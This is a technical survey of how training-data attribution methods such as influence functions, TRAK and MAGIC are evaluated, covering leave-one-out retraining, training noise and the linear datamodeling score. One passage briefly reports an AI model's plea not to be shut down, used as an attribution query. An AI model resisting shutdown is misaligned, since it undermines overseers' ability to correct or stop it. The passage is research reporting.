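# Benchmarks and metrics for judging training-data attribution methods

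## What an attribution score claims and how it can be tested

Training-data attribution traces a machine-learning model's behavior back to the data it learned from. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it does well on a large set of training examples. For an image classifier, a training example is usually a picture with its label; for a language model, it is a document or a passage of text. An attribution method takes a trained model and one thing the model did, and gives every training example a score that estimates how much it contributed. People use these scores to explain predictions, find mislabeled or poisoned data, and decide what to train on. Nobody can look up the true contribution of a document to a model with billions of parameters, so much of the research is about how to check the scores.

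Suppose a user asks a language model "What is the diameter of the moon?" and it answers "3,475 kilometers", an example from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023). The question and answer together are the *query*. To attribute the answer, a researcher first needs a *model output function*, which maps a query and a set of parameters to one real number. For the moon question, that number could be the log-probability of the answer or the loss, the error measure that training minimizes. For a classifier, it could be the logit of the correct class, the raw score before conversion into a probability. In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues used the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. They decided against recording only whether the classifier was right, because a right-or-wrong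 record discards the classifier's confidence and suits a linear fit badly.

An *attribution score* is the number that a method gives to one training example for its contribution to one model output. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as one that takes a query and a training set of n examples and returns n scores, so each query gets its own set of scores. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched a web-text collection of 365 million examples. A full attribution of the moon answer over that collection would consist of 365 million scores.

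Papers differ on what the sign of a score means. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) write their formula in terms of the loss, and a positive score there means the example is harmful.

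### The counterfactual reading

Most methods estimate a counterfactual: what the model would have done had its training data been different. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, put it as the question of how a prediction would change if the model had never had a given training point. Write $\theta(\mathcal{D})$ for the parameters that training on the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ produces, $z_q$ for the query and $f$ for the model output function. The *leave-one-out effect* of example $z_m$ is

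$$f(z_q,\theta(\mathcal{D}\setminus\{z_m\})) - f(z_q,\theta(\mathcal{D})).$$

If $f$ is the log-probability of "3,475 kilometers", a negative difference means that the model would have assigned this answer a lower probability without the document.

Removal is only one possible change. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, ask what would happen if a text were added to the training set. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, leave the data unchanged and add up how much the query's loss fell at each training step that used the example. They argue that removal is the worse counterfactual when a dataset contains copies. If ten websites carry the same page about the moon, deleting one copy leaves nine, and the model's answer probably stays the same, although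 the ten pages together may be the whole reason for it. A score near zero and a large score could then both be correct because they measure different things. The meaning of "influence" depends on the behavior measured, the change made to the data and the training process assumed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, call this set of choices an influence specification.

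A more common confusion is between "this document supports the answer" and "removing this document would change the answer". Worledge and colleagues call the first kind of attribution *corroborative* and the second *contributive*. Whether a page corroborates "3,475 kilometers" depends only on the page and the answer, so the page need not have been in the training data. Contribution also depends on the model and the rest of its training set. An astronomy site may state the moon's diameter correctly and still make no difference, because thousands of other pages state it too. A page that never mentions the moon may matter, for instance by teaching the model to answer questions about size in kilometers.

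Conversely, when a model is wrong, a passage can contribute to its statement without supporting it. *ContextCite* (2024), which deals with text in a model's prompt rather than in its training data, describes a model that misreads a source. The prompt doesn't support the resulting statement, so a search for support may find nothing, but a contributive method should still find the misread passage.

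The contributive claim is ambiguous unless we define what counts as a change in the answer. Worledge and colleagues consider a model that answers "3,475 kilometers". If removing a document changed the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", they would count the document as contributive, because the new answer no longer implies the original. They would not count it if the answer became "3,475,000 meters", which means the same thing. A test based on the loss ignores this distinction, because it measures how probable the exact words "3,475 kilometers" are after the removal, regardless of what the model would now answer.

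### The methods

*Influence functions*, which Koh and Liang brought from robust statistics into deep learning, estimate the counterfactual without retraining. The derivation gives example $z_m$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training objective, considers how the best parameters would shift, and takes the derivative at $\epsilon = 0$. The chain rule then carries the shift through to the model output:

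$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(z_q,\theta^\star)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

Here $\theta^\star$ are the trained parameters and $L$ is the training loss. The gradient on the right contains the slope of the example's loss with respect to each parameter, which gives the direction in which the example pulls the model. The gradient on the left gives the sensitivity of the query's output to each parameter. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse, between the two gradients, accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain the parameters, so a pull moves the model further in a direction they hardly constrain. Removing one of $n$ examples amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted leave-one-out effect is $-\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)/n$.

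The formula assumes that training reached a single best set of parameters, which rarely happens in large neural networks, so researchers usually replace $H$ with a better-behaved approximation plus a small "damping" term that guarantees an inverse. The Hessian is also too large to store for a language model, since a model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries. *K-FAC* (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately and builds the layer's matrix out of two much smaller ones, which are quick to invert. *EK-FAC* keeps the directions that K-FAC finds (the eigenvectors) but re-estimates how strongly the loss curves along each of them (the eigenvalues). Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models of up to 52 billion parameters, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still uses it for fine-tuning data.

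*Gradient similarity* drops the Hessian. It compares the gradient of the query's loss with that of the training example's loss, either by their dot product (Grad-Dot) or by the cosine of the angle between them (Grad-Cos), which ignores their lengths. *TracIn*, the method of Garima and colleagues, applies the dot product along the course of training. In its practical form it takes k saved checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters $w_{t_1},\dots,w_{t_k}$ from different moments of the run, and computes

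$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z_m,w_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(z_q,w_{t_i}),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the step size at the time. This needs no matrix inversion, but as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the use of only a few selected checkpoints can cost accuracy.

*TRAK*, from Park and colleagues, approximates the network by a simpler model that is linear in its gradients, for which good attribution formulas already exist. It compresses the gradients by random projection to make this computationally feasible and uses a few trained models. *TrackStar*, from Chang and colleagues, adapts these techniques to language model pretraining data. It rescales each gradient with statistics that the training optimizer already collects, reduces the weight of components that all queries of a task share (such as the wording of a question template), and scales every gradient to the same length so that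 examples with unusually large gradients do not rank at the top for every query.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, an attribution method for models that have not converged or were trained in several stages. Tracing one example's effect exactly through every later update would require storing the whole training run. SOURCE instead divides the run into a few segments and assumes that gradients and curvature behave similarly throughout each one, so it needs only a few checkpoints (six in the paper's experiments).

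*Datamodels*, by Ilyas and colleagues, uses a compute-intensive method. It trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each model's output on the query, and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples were present. The regression weights are the scores. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on half-size subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

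Two simpler approaches serve mainly as comparisons. *Representation similarity* measures how similar the model's internal activations are for a training example and the query, often using the last hidden layer. *BM25* is a standard text-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. It is a valuable baseline because it uses nothing from the model. If BM25 does well on a test, a method can pass that test without any information about what the model learned.

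### Rank correlation, recall and random seeds

Attribution methods produce scores on different and often arbitrary scales, so many tests compare only the order. *Spearman's rank correlation* replaces each value by its rank and measures how well two rankings agree: 1 for the same order, around 0 for no relation, −1 for exact reversal. For n items without ties it equals

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

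where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item i. Suppose a method predicts which of five changes to the training data will move an output most, and retraining confirms its order except that the top two are swapped. Then ρ is 0.9. *Kendall's tau*, which Li and colleagues use, counts the pairs that the two rankings put in the same order and would give 0.8 for the same case, so figures from the two measures are not comparable. Neither shows whether a method got the size of an effect right.

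When the correct training examples are known, *Recall@k* is the share of them that a method ranks in its top k. If four documents state the moon's diameter and three are in a method's top ten, Recall@10 is 0.75. Some papers use the name for a more lenient measure. Chang and colleagues count the share of facts for which at least one supporting passage appears in the top ten, so the same search would count as a full success. The stricter measure can't reach 1 when there are more than k correct examples. With forty correct documents, for instance, the highest possible Recall@10 is 0.25.

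Two training runs on identical data give somewhat different models if their random seeds differ. A *random seed* is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and in training it typically fixes the initial parameters and the order of the training data. The resulting variation, called *training noise*, can obscure the effect of a single document. Bae and colleagues therefore define the target as the average output over the random choices in training, which they estimate by retraining several times. This average describes the training procedure and may not fit the one model that a company deployed. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) warn in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that the seed alone can significantly alter an example's influence.

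### Why looking at the top examples is weak evidence

One way to check an attribution score is to read the highest-ranked examples and see whether they make sense. Park and colleagues say this can be a useful sanity check but call it "subjective and unreliable". A reader judges resemblance, which can differ from influence. Koh and Liang show this with a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. One training image, correctly labeled 7, made the model *less* likely to recognize a certain test image as a 7, because the two 7s were very different by the model's measure. Comparing raw pixels misses such cases because it counts every training 7 as helpful to every test 7.

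A training text's apparent relevance is not evidence that the model would have answered differently without it, but language models make that inference more tempting. Grosse and colleagues ranked training texts by their estimated influence on an AI assistant's plea not to be shut down. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top-ranked text was a science-fiction scene in which a crew talks to the computer Hal before an engine burn. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts included a passage on Anglican bishops and a news report on coalition politics, which shared little with the plea except words such as "continue" and "existing". Most readers will find the Hal scene the better explanation, but the larger model might have given the same answer without it, and the smaller model's top texts may be accurate if that model relies on word overlap.

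*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi et al., 2020) separates the *plausibility* of an explanation, whether it convinces users, from its *faithfulness*, whether it reflects how the model reached its output. Reading the top-ranked examples tests plausibility but not faithfulness, because BM25 would find convincing pages about the moon even for a model that was never trained on them.

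Researchers have therefore devised tests whose outcome does not hang on a reader's impression:

1. Remove one example, retrain, and compare the change in the output with the score.
2. Train on many random subsets of the data and check whether summed scores predict the order of the resulting outputs. The rank correlation is the linear datamodeling score (LDS).
3. Remove the examples that a method ranks highest, retrain, and measure how far the output moves. Like the LDS, this takes enough retraining runs to average out the noise.
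4. Where a language model is too large to retrain, use a cheaper substitute, such as a short extra training step on the retrieved examples.
5. Ask for the source of a fact or property when the documents that contain it are known.
6. Plant the cause: poison some examples, mislabel them or insert unique marker texts ("canaries"), and see whether the method finds them.
7. Run sanity checks, for instance whether the scores change when random parameters replace the trained ones.
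8. Use the scores for a practical job, such as cleaning or selecting data, and measure the benefit.
9. Try to manipulate the scores on purpose.

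## Retraining with one example removed

The most direct way to check attribution scores is to compare them with true leave-one-out effects. A researcher picks a query and a set of training examples, then retrains without each example in turn. The *leave-one-out correlation* is the correlation between the measured effects and those the attribution method predicted. Fifty removals take at least 51 training runs, one on the full data and fifty on the reduced sets. The same runs work for every query, so researchers usually average the correlation over several queries. Some report Spearman's rank correlation, and others report *Pearson's correlation*, which measures how closely the pairs of values follow a straight line.

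The result depends on which examples evaluators remove and where retraining begins. They can remove a random sample or the examples with the most extreme scores. A *cold start* trains a new model from its initial parameters. A *warm start* continues training the finished model for a while without the example, which takes much less compute.

### Agreement in convex models

Koh and Liang began with logistic regression, a linear classifier, on 55,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. They took one misclassified digit as the query and removed, one at a time, the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects. Predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They then tried a support vector machine, another linear classifier, whose loss has a kink where the derivatives do not exist. The plain formula considerably overestimated the effects, but computing it on a smoothed version of the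 loss gave a Pearson correlation of 0.95 for the 100 most influential images. Their last model was a small convolutional network (a neural network for images) with 2,616 parameters, which had not converged after 500,000 training steps. With damping and a warm start, the correlation for the 100 most influential images was 0.86.

Logistic regression suits this test because its loss, with a standard penalty on large parameters, is *strictly convex*, meaning it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Every run that converges ends at that point, whatever the seed, so any difference after a removal comes from the removal. The influence formula approximates how far the lowest point moves. For example, a model with one parameter $\theta$ can learn the average of n numbers by minimizing the mean of $\tfrac12(\theta-x_i)^2$. The Hessian is 1, and the formula predicts that removing $x_m$ will shift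 the parameter by $(\theta^\star-x_m)/n$. The exact shift is $(\theta^\star-x_m)/(n-1)$. The predicted and exact shifts differ by the same factor for every example, so their correlation is exactly 1.

The network's correlation of 0.86 covers only images with large predicted effects, so it doesn't show whether the predictions are accurate for other images. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) used a similar network and also found good agreement for the top 100 images, but much lower agreement for images near the 30th percentile of the scores. The lower agreement may not matter to someone who wants only the top few examples.

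### The finding that influence functions are fragile

Basu and colleagues mainly wanted to see what happens in larger networks. Their pessimistic answer is now mostly of historical interest, since later work changed how to read it. They started with tiny networks on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. As they widened the network from 8 to 50 units, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56. It also dropped considerably in a network eight layers deep. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-like, and 0.51 without it.

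On MNIST, for the query with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for a small convolutional network, 0.51 for the larger LeNet and 0.22 for ResNet50, a much deeper network. The pattern was less clear on CIFAR-10, where VGG13, which is also fairly deep, reached 0.63, and more without weight decay. Each figure comes from a single query and 40 highly ranked training images, and in the small network the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the query. Some of the apparent effect of architecture could therefore be due to the choice of query.

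On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, Basu and colleagues removed single images, continued training for two more passes over the data, and found correlations below 0.15 for both of their queries. When they continued training without removing anything, as a control, the loss on one query fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. If extra training alone can change the loss that much, the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million may be undetectable, and we can learn little about the influence estimates from the low correlations. Bae and colleagues, in the 2024 paper that introduced SOURCE, warn more generally that, after a warm start, the measured change may come from the additional training steps and not the missing example.

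### Why a single example disappears in the noise

Training minimizes the average loss over n examples, so each example has a weight of 1/n, and a large dataset usually contains others with much the same effect on the model. The effect of removing one example therefore tends to shrink as the dataset grows, but differences between random seeds need not. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) tested whether true leave-one-out effects stood out from this noise in an experiment on all 60,000 MNIST training images, using ten seeds and five checkpoints per seed. Over 1,000 pairs of training and test images, the mean p-value was 0.761, well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Only a minority of pairs showed a consistent effect.

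Averaging over more runs reduces the noise, though slowly. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating one example's effect to within a standard deviation of σ requires training at least on the order of 1/σ² models, or n/σ² for a whole training set of n examples. Suppose the log-probability of an answer varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing a certain document lowers it by 0.01. The average of R runs has a standard error of $0.1/\sqrt{R}$. To bring that down to 0.005, half the size of the effect, a researcher needs $(0.1/0.005)^2 = 400$ runs without the document. (The full-data average also needs repeated runs, but its error shifts all effects on a query equally, so it doesn't change the correlation.) Doing this for 50,000 documents takes 20 million runs. At one minute per run, a single machine would need 38 years, and halving the error would take four times as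 long.

Without the averaging, the "ground truth" can vary widely with training details such as the initialization. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured this variation. They trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images, and computed every leave-one-out effect under four different initializations. Each model trained with an example removed started from the same initialization as the full-data model it was compared with. The effects found under different initializations had an average Pearson correlation of only 0.043. The correlation was 0.112 when the order of the data was changed instead, and 0.147 when the batch size (the number of examples per training step) was changed. The top tenths of two rankings from different initializations overlapped by about 19%, compared with 10% expected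 by chance.

These figures limit what any attribution method can score. Imagine a method that predicts the average effect of every example perfectly. If the noise is independent between seeds, its expected correlation with effects from a single initialization is only about $\sqrt{0.043} \approx 0.21$. A leave-one-out correlation of 0.2 could thus come from a poor method or from an excellent one, and only repeated runs can tell the two apart. (Whether a method's own scores stay the same across seeds is a separate matter, which belongs with the sanity checks.)

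K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out effects make sense as a gold standard only for convex problems, and they recommend averaging influence over many model states. But an average can hide important variation between runs. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, compare two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the second raises it by a full point, but only in one run out of ten. The average effects are equal, but someone who can train only one model should remove the first, while someone who trains many models and keeps the best should remove the second. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, also found training examples whose removal greatly changed the spread of a model's outputs between runs but barely changed the average.

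### The proximal Bregman response function

Noise is only part of the reason for low correlations. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that in neural networks, influence functions are fairly accurate estimates of something other than the leave-one-out effect. They split the disagreement into five parts. Three come from a difference in target:

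- The formula describes small changes around the finished model, while a cold start can end in a different minimum.
- Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
- The formula assumes that training has converged. If it hasn't, retraining also includes the progress that the model would have made anyway.

The other two are errors in the ordinary sense. The formula replaces a curve with a straight line, and the software solves the resulting equations only approximately.

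The *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF) is the target that remains once the first three differences are built into the definition. Start from the finished model, with parameters $\theta^s$, and look for new parameters that do worse on example $z_m$ while changing as little else as possible:

$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(h_\theta(x_i),h_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac1n L(z_m,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

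Here $h_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output on training input $x_i$. The first term penalizes departures from the finished model's predictions on the training data. It measures them with a *Bregman divergence*, $D_i$, which for a squared-error loss is the squared difference between new and old outputs, up to a constant factor. The second term rewards a higher loss on $z_m$, as a proxy for forgetting it. The third keeps the parameters near their old values, with damping strength λ. The predicted effect on a query is the difference between its output under $\theta_{\text{PBRF}}$ and under $\theta^s$. Computing it requires some further optimization starting from the finished model, but no training from scratch.

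To compare the targets, Bae and colleagues removed random examples from MNIST training sets and correlated the influence estimates with the change in test loss under each definition. The Spearman correlations were:

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
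| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals per network, chance alone easily produces correlations of 0.2 in either direction, so no value in the cold-start column is distinguishable from zero. The gap between that column and the last column is much too large to be chance. For logistic regression, all five sources of disagreement were small, as the theory predicts. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they saw no strong relationship between the disagreement and a network's depth.

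A low leave-one-out correlation therefore doesn't prove that the influence function was computed badly, because the estimate may be accurate for the PBRF while the PBRF differs from the effect of retraining. Whether the method is still useful depends on what the user wants to know. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding influential or mislabeled examples. But a company deciding whether to leave a document out of its next training run needs to know the effect of cold-start retraining, so a low correlation in the first column counts against the method even if the correlation in the third is high. Using the PBRF as a gold standard is also somewhat circular, because its definition closely follows the assumptions of influence functions. High agreement with the PBRF is evidence that the approximation is sound, but not that the PBRF is worth approximating.

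### Where the test still works

For convex models, the leave-one-out correlation remains a good test because training noise is negligible and the different definitions of the effect nearly coincide. For neural networks, it can work on small datasets if researchers control the seeds and repeat the runs. Reusing the same seed is not enough, because deleting an example from a shuffled list moves every later example forward one place and changes all subsequent batches.

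*LoRIF* (2026) describes a careful version with GPT2-small, an early language model, fine-tuned on 1,024 passages from Wikipedia. The experimenters chose 50 passages at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models with one of the chosen passages removed, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared the same initialization and batches, except that the batch with the removed passage was one example short. Averaged over 487 queries, the Spearman correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF, an influence method that compresses gradients to save storage, and 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method of the same type. The reported confidence intervals don't overlap, but they account only for the choice of queries. All queries share the same 50 removals and training runs, so noise from a run affects every query at once, a problem that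 *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) analyzes for tests on random subsets. Both methods clearly have some ability to predict the effects of single removals, but LoRIF's lead is less certain.

When only the finished model is available, researchers can use a warm start with a control. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) uses 100 seeds for the further training and adjusts the results for the effect of further training alone. Neither design is practical for a model whose training takes weeks. After their ImageNet experiment, Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of examples instead of single ones, because the effect of a larger change to the data is more likely to stand out from the noise.

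## Predicting the outputs of models retrained on random subsets

One way to remove a large group is to leave out a random half of the training data. Each retrained model provides evidence about all the examples at once. Ilyas and colleagues used such removals to check their datamodels, which predict the output for a subset by summing the regression weights of the examples in it. They drew new random subsets of CIFAR-10, trained 100 models on each, and averaged the models' outputs on a query. The predictions agreed almost perfectly with these averages, and the agreement also held within individual queries.

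Park and colleagues turned this check into a metric for any attribution method. They replaced the regression weights with the method's scores and summed the scores of the examples in a subset to predict the output of a model trained on that subset. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) measures how well these predictions match the outputs of the retrained models, and it has become the most common metric in the field.

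### Definition and protocol

Write $\tau_i$ for the score that a method gives training example i for the query $z_q$. The LDS for this query takes four steps:

1. Draw m random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, each containing the same fraction α of the examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query, $f(z_q,\theta(S_j))$.
3. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples it contains.
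4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the outputs and the sums:

$$\mathrm{LDS}(z_q)=\rho\Big(\big\{f(z_q,\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big).$$

A method's LDS is the average over many queries. Some papers instead add up the scores of the removed examples to predict the change in the output. This gives the same ranking, because the scores of the kept and removed examples add up to the same total.

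In the original protocol, Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each containing half of the training data, trained five models on each subset, and averaged their outputs. The output was the log-odds of the correct answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where p is the model's probability for that answer. They computed the correlation for 2,000 validation examples. They used the same 500 models for every query and method, so comparing another method required no further retraining.

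Suppose a training set has only four examples, a, b, c and d, and a method gives them the scores 4, 2, 1 and 0. There are six subsets of half the size:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Retrained output | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 6 | 1 | 2.0 | 4 |
| ac | 5 | 2 | 2.6 | 1 |
| ad | 4 | 3 | 2.2 | 3 |
| bc | 3 | 4 | 2.4 | 2 |
| bd | 2 | 5 | 1.9 | 5 |
| cd | 1 | 6 | 0.9 | 6 |

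The squared rank differences add up to 14, so the LDS is $1-\frac{6\cdot 14}{6\cdot 35}=0.6$. Most of the error comes from the pair ab, and the correlation over the other five pairs is 0.9. Examples a and b are redundant, like two copies of a web page. Either one brings the output to about 2 when paired with d, but the output is no higher when they are paired with each other. The method added their scores as if each contributed separately.

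### What the correlation measures

Like any rank correlation, the LDS doesn't measure the size of effects. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the LDS either, because all subsets have the same size. A method can therefore get a perfect LDS and still be wrong about whether a given example helps or hurts.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, derive an identity that helps to interpret the number. Suppose that the true effects $e_i$ of the training examples simply add up. Then, over random subsets of a fixed size, Pearson's correlation between the two sums equals Pearson's correlation between the two lists of individual values:

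$$\operatorname{corr}_{S}\Big(\textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\tau_i,\ \sum_{i\in S}e_i\Big)=\operatorname{corr}_{i}\big(\tau_i,e_i\big).$$

The LDS assesses the whole list of scores, including those of the thousands of examples that each matter very little. If ten of 50,000 examples have an effect of 1 and the rest have effects of +0.02 or −0.02 in equal numbers, a method that scores the top ten exactly right and gives everything else a zero would reach a Pearson correlation of only about 0.58, because the small effects together account for two thirds of the variation. That method would still be good enough for someone who wants only the ten most influential documents. The LDS uses Spearman's correlation, but the two measures are usually close for sums over many examples.

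The fraction α does not appear in the identity, but it matters once there is training noise. With additive effects, the variance that the choice of subset causes in the output is proportional to α(1 − α), which is largest at one half. If each subset omits only 1% of the data, this variance is about 25 times smaller, while the noise between seeds stays roughly the same. Half-size subsets are therefore a sensible choice when the seed varies. (How many subsets and runs a reliable LDS takes is a question for a later section.)

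### Datamodels as an approximate oracle

Datamodels do well on the LDS almost by construction. For each query, the regression looks for the list of scores β that solves

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\Big(\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\beta_i-f(z_q,\theta(S_j))\Big)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1,$$

where the last term pushes small scores to zero. The LDS then asks whether sums of these scores predict the outputs on further subsets of the same kind. Park and colleagues call datamodels an "oracle" of sorts for this reason. The price is tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs, so the oracle is mainly useful as a reference point on small problems. If a datamodel fitted with plenty of runs reaches an LDS of 0.6, a cheaper method with 0.55 has little left to gain.

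The four-example case shows why the oracle is only approximate. Fitting the six outputs by least squares, without the penalty term, gives scores of 1.4 for a, 1.15 for b, 0.95 for c and 0.5 for d, and raises the LDS only from 0.6 to 0.66. Scores of 3, 1.5, 2 and 0 would reach 0.77, but least squares doesn't find them because it minimizes the size of the errors, not the number of misplaced ranks. No scores can reach 1, because the output is higher for ad than for ab, which requires d to have a higher score than b, and higher for bc than for cd, which requires the opposite.

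### From TRAK to methods for language models

Park and colleagues introduced the metric in 2023 and used it to compare TRAK with existing methods. They tested ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and on a two-class version of it, ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and the language model BERT fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question. In each case, they retrained the models on subsets half the size of the training set. Influence functions, TracIn and representation similarity predicted the retrained outputs poorly. TRAK did about as well as datamodels on CIFAR-10 and the question-answering task, with 100 to 1,000 times less computing time.

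TRAK had some advantages on this test. It sets small scores to zero, and Park and colleagues tuned the cutoff to maximize the LDS on a set of trained models. Partly to cope with duplicated examples, it also averages over models trained on random subsets, so its models resemble those in the test. Both choices are legitimate, but a lead on the LDS after making them may not carry over to other tests.

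The methods that followed TRAK used the same metric. To test SOURCE, Bae and colleagues drew 100 subsets and retrained the model 5 to 100 times on each, depending on the task. They found that SOURCE predicted the effect of removing groups of examples more accurately than earlier methods did, most clearly for the models it was designed for, which had not converged or were trained in several stages.

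The LDS requires only a method's scores, so it can also compare methods that work on very different principles. *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes many slightly perturbed copies of a model and measures whether the losses on a training example and on the query rise and fall together across the copies. With ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, this reached a higher LDS than TRAK and LoGRA and about the same as EK-FAC.

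Scores on language models have been modest. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, trained GPT-2-small from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, which they split into 232,585 sequences. They then retrained it on 100 subsets, each containing half the sequences, and used 487 further sequences as queries. EK-FAC reached an LDS of 0.15, TRAK 0.13, LoGRA 0.11 and TracIn 0.06. The confidence intervals of roughly ±0.01 separate EK-FAC from the other methods but do not separate TRAK from LoGRA.

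Li, Le and colleagues also proposed improving attribution methods by learning how much weight to give the gradients from each part of the network. This raised EK-FAC's LDS to 0.18. On ResNet-18, trained on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and also tested with half-size subsets, it raised TracIn from 0.11 to 0.24 and TRAK from 0.17 to 0.23. TracIn, the simplest method, thus caught up with the more elaborate TRAK. They deny that this is "metric hacking". The LDS is not used to learn the weights, and the same weights also helped to find mislabeled images.

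An LDS means little outside the setting in which it was measured. Using half-size subsets, Li, Le and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.18 for TracIn on an image generator fine-tuned on paintings, but 0.01 on a generator trained on small photographs of cars and horses. When methods have similar accuracy, the choice between them may depend on the resources they need. *LoRIF* matches or exceeds LoGRA's attribution quality with up to 20 times less storage, on models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters.

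### A single training run as the target

The highest scores so far come from a method that also has a different target. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, start by splitting the expected error of a prediction $\hat f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f).$$

Here f is the output after training on a given subset, and the averages run over random seeds. No attribution method can reduce the second part, because it doesn't depend on the data. Park and colleagues shrink it by averaging five models per subset. Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate it by fixing the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that each subset produces exactly one model. They remove an example by setting its weight in the training loss to zero, which leaves the other examples in their original batches.

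A score for a single run predicts what this particular model would have done if only its training data had been different. That suits an engineer investigating a deployed model, but someone choosing data for a new run with a new seed needs the average over seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that the single-run problem is harder in one sense, because averaging perfect single-run predictions over many seeds would perfectly predict the mean, but knowing the mean isn't enough to predict any one run.

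MAGIC gives every training example a weight, initially 1, and scores the example by the exact derivative of the query's output with respect to that weight. It computes these derivatives by working backward through every step of training. Influence functions estimate a similar quantity from the finished model and an approximate Hessian instead of the actual training run.

The results below come from different protocols, so only figures within a row are directly comparable:

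| Source | Model and training data | Removed | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Le and colleagues | GPT-2-small, WikiText-103 | 50% | TracIn 0.06, LoGRA 0.11, TRAK 0.13, EK-FAC 0.15 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | earlier methods 0.25, MAGIC 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, fine-tuning on instructions | 1% | earlier methods about 0, MAGIC 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | MAGIC 0.91 |
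| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 5% | MAGIC 0.78 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-2-style model, fine-tuning on children's stories | 1% | MAGIC 0.995 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-2-style model, fine-tuning on children's stories | 5% | MAGIC 0.996 |

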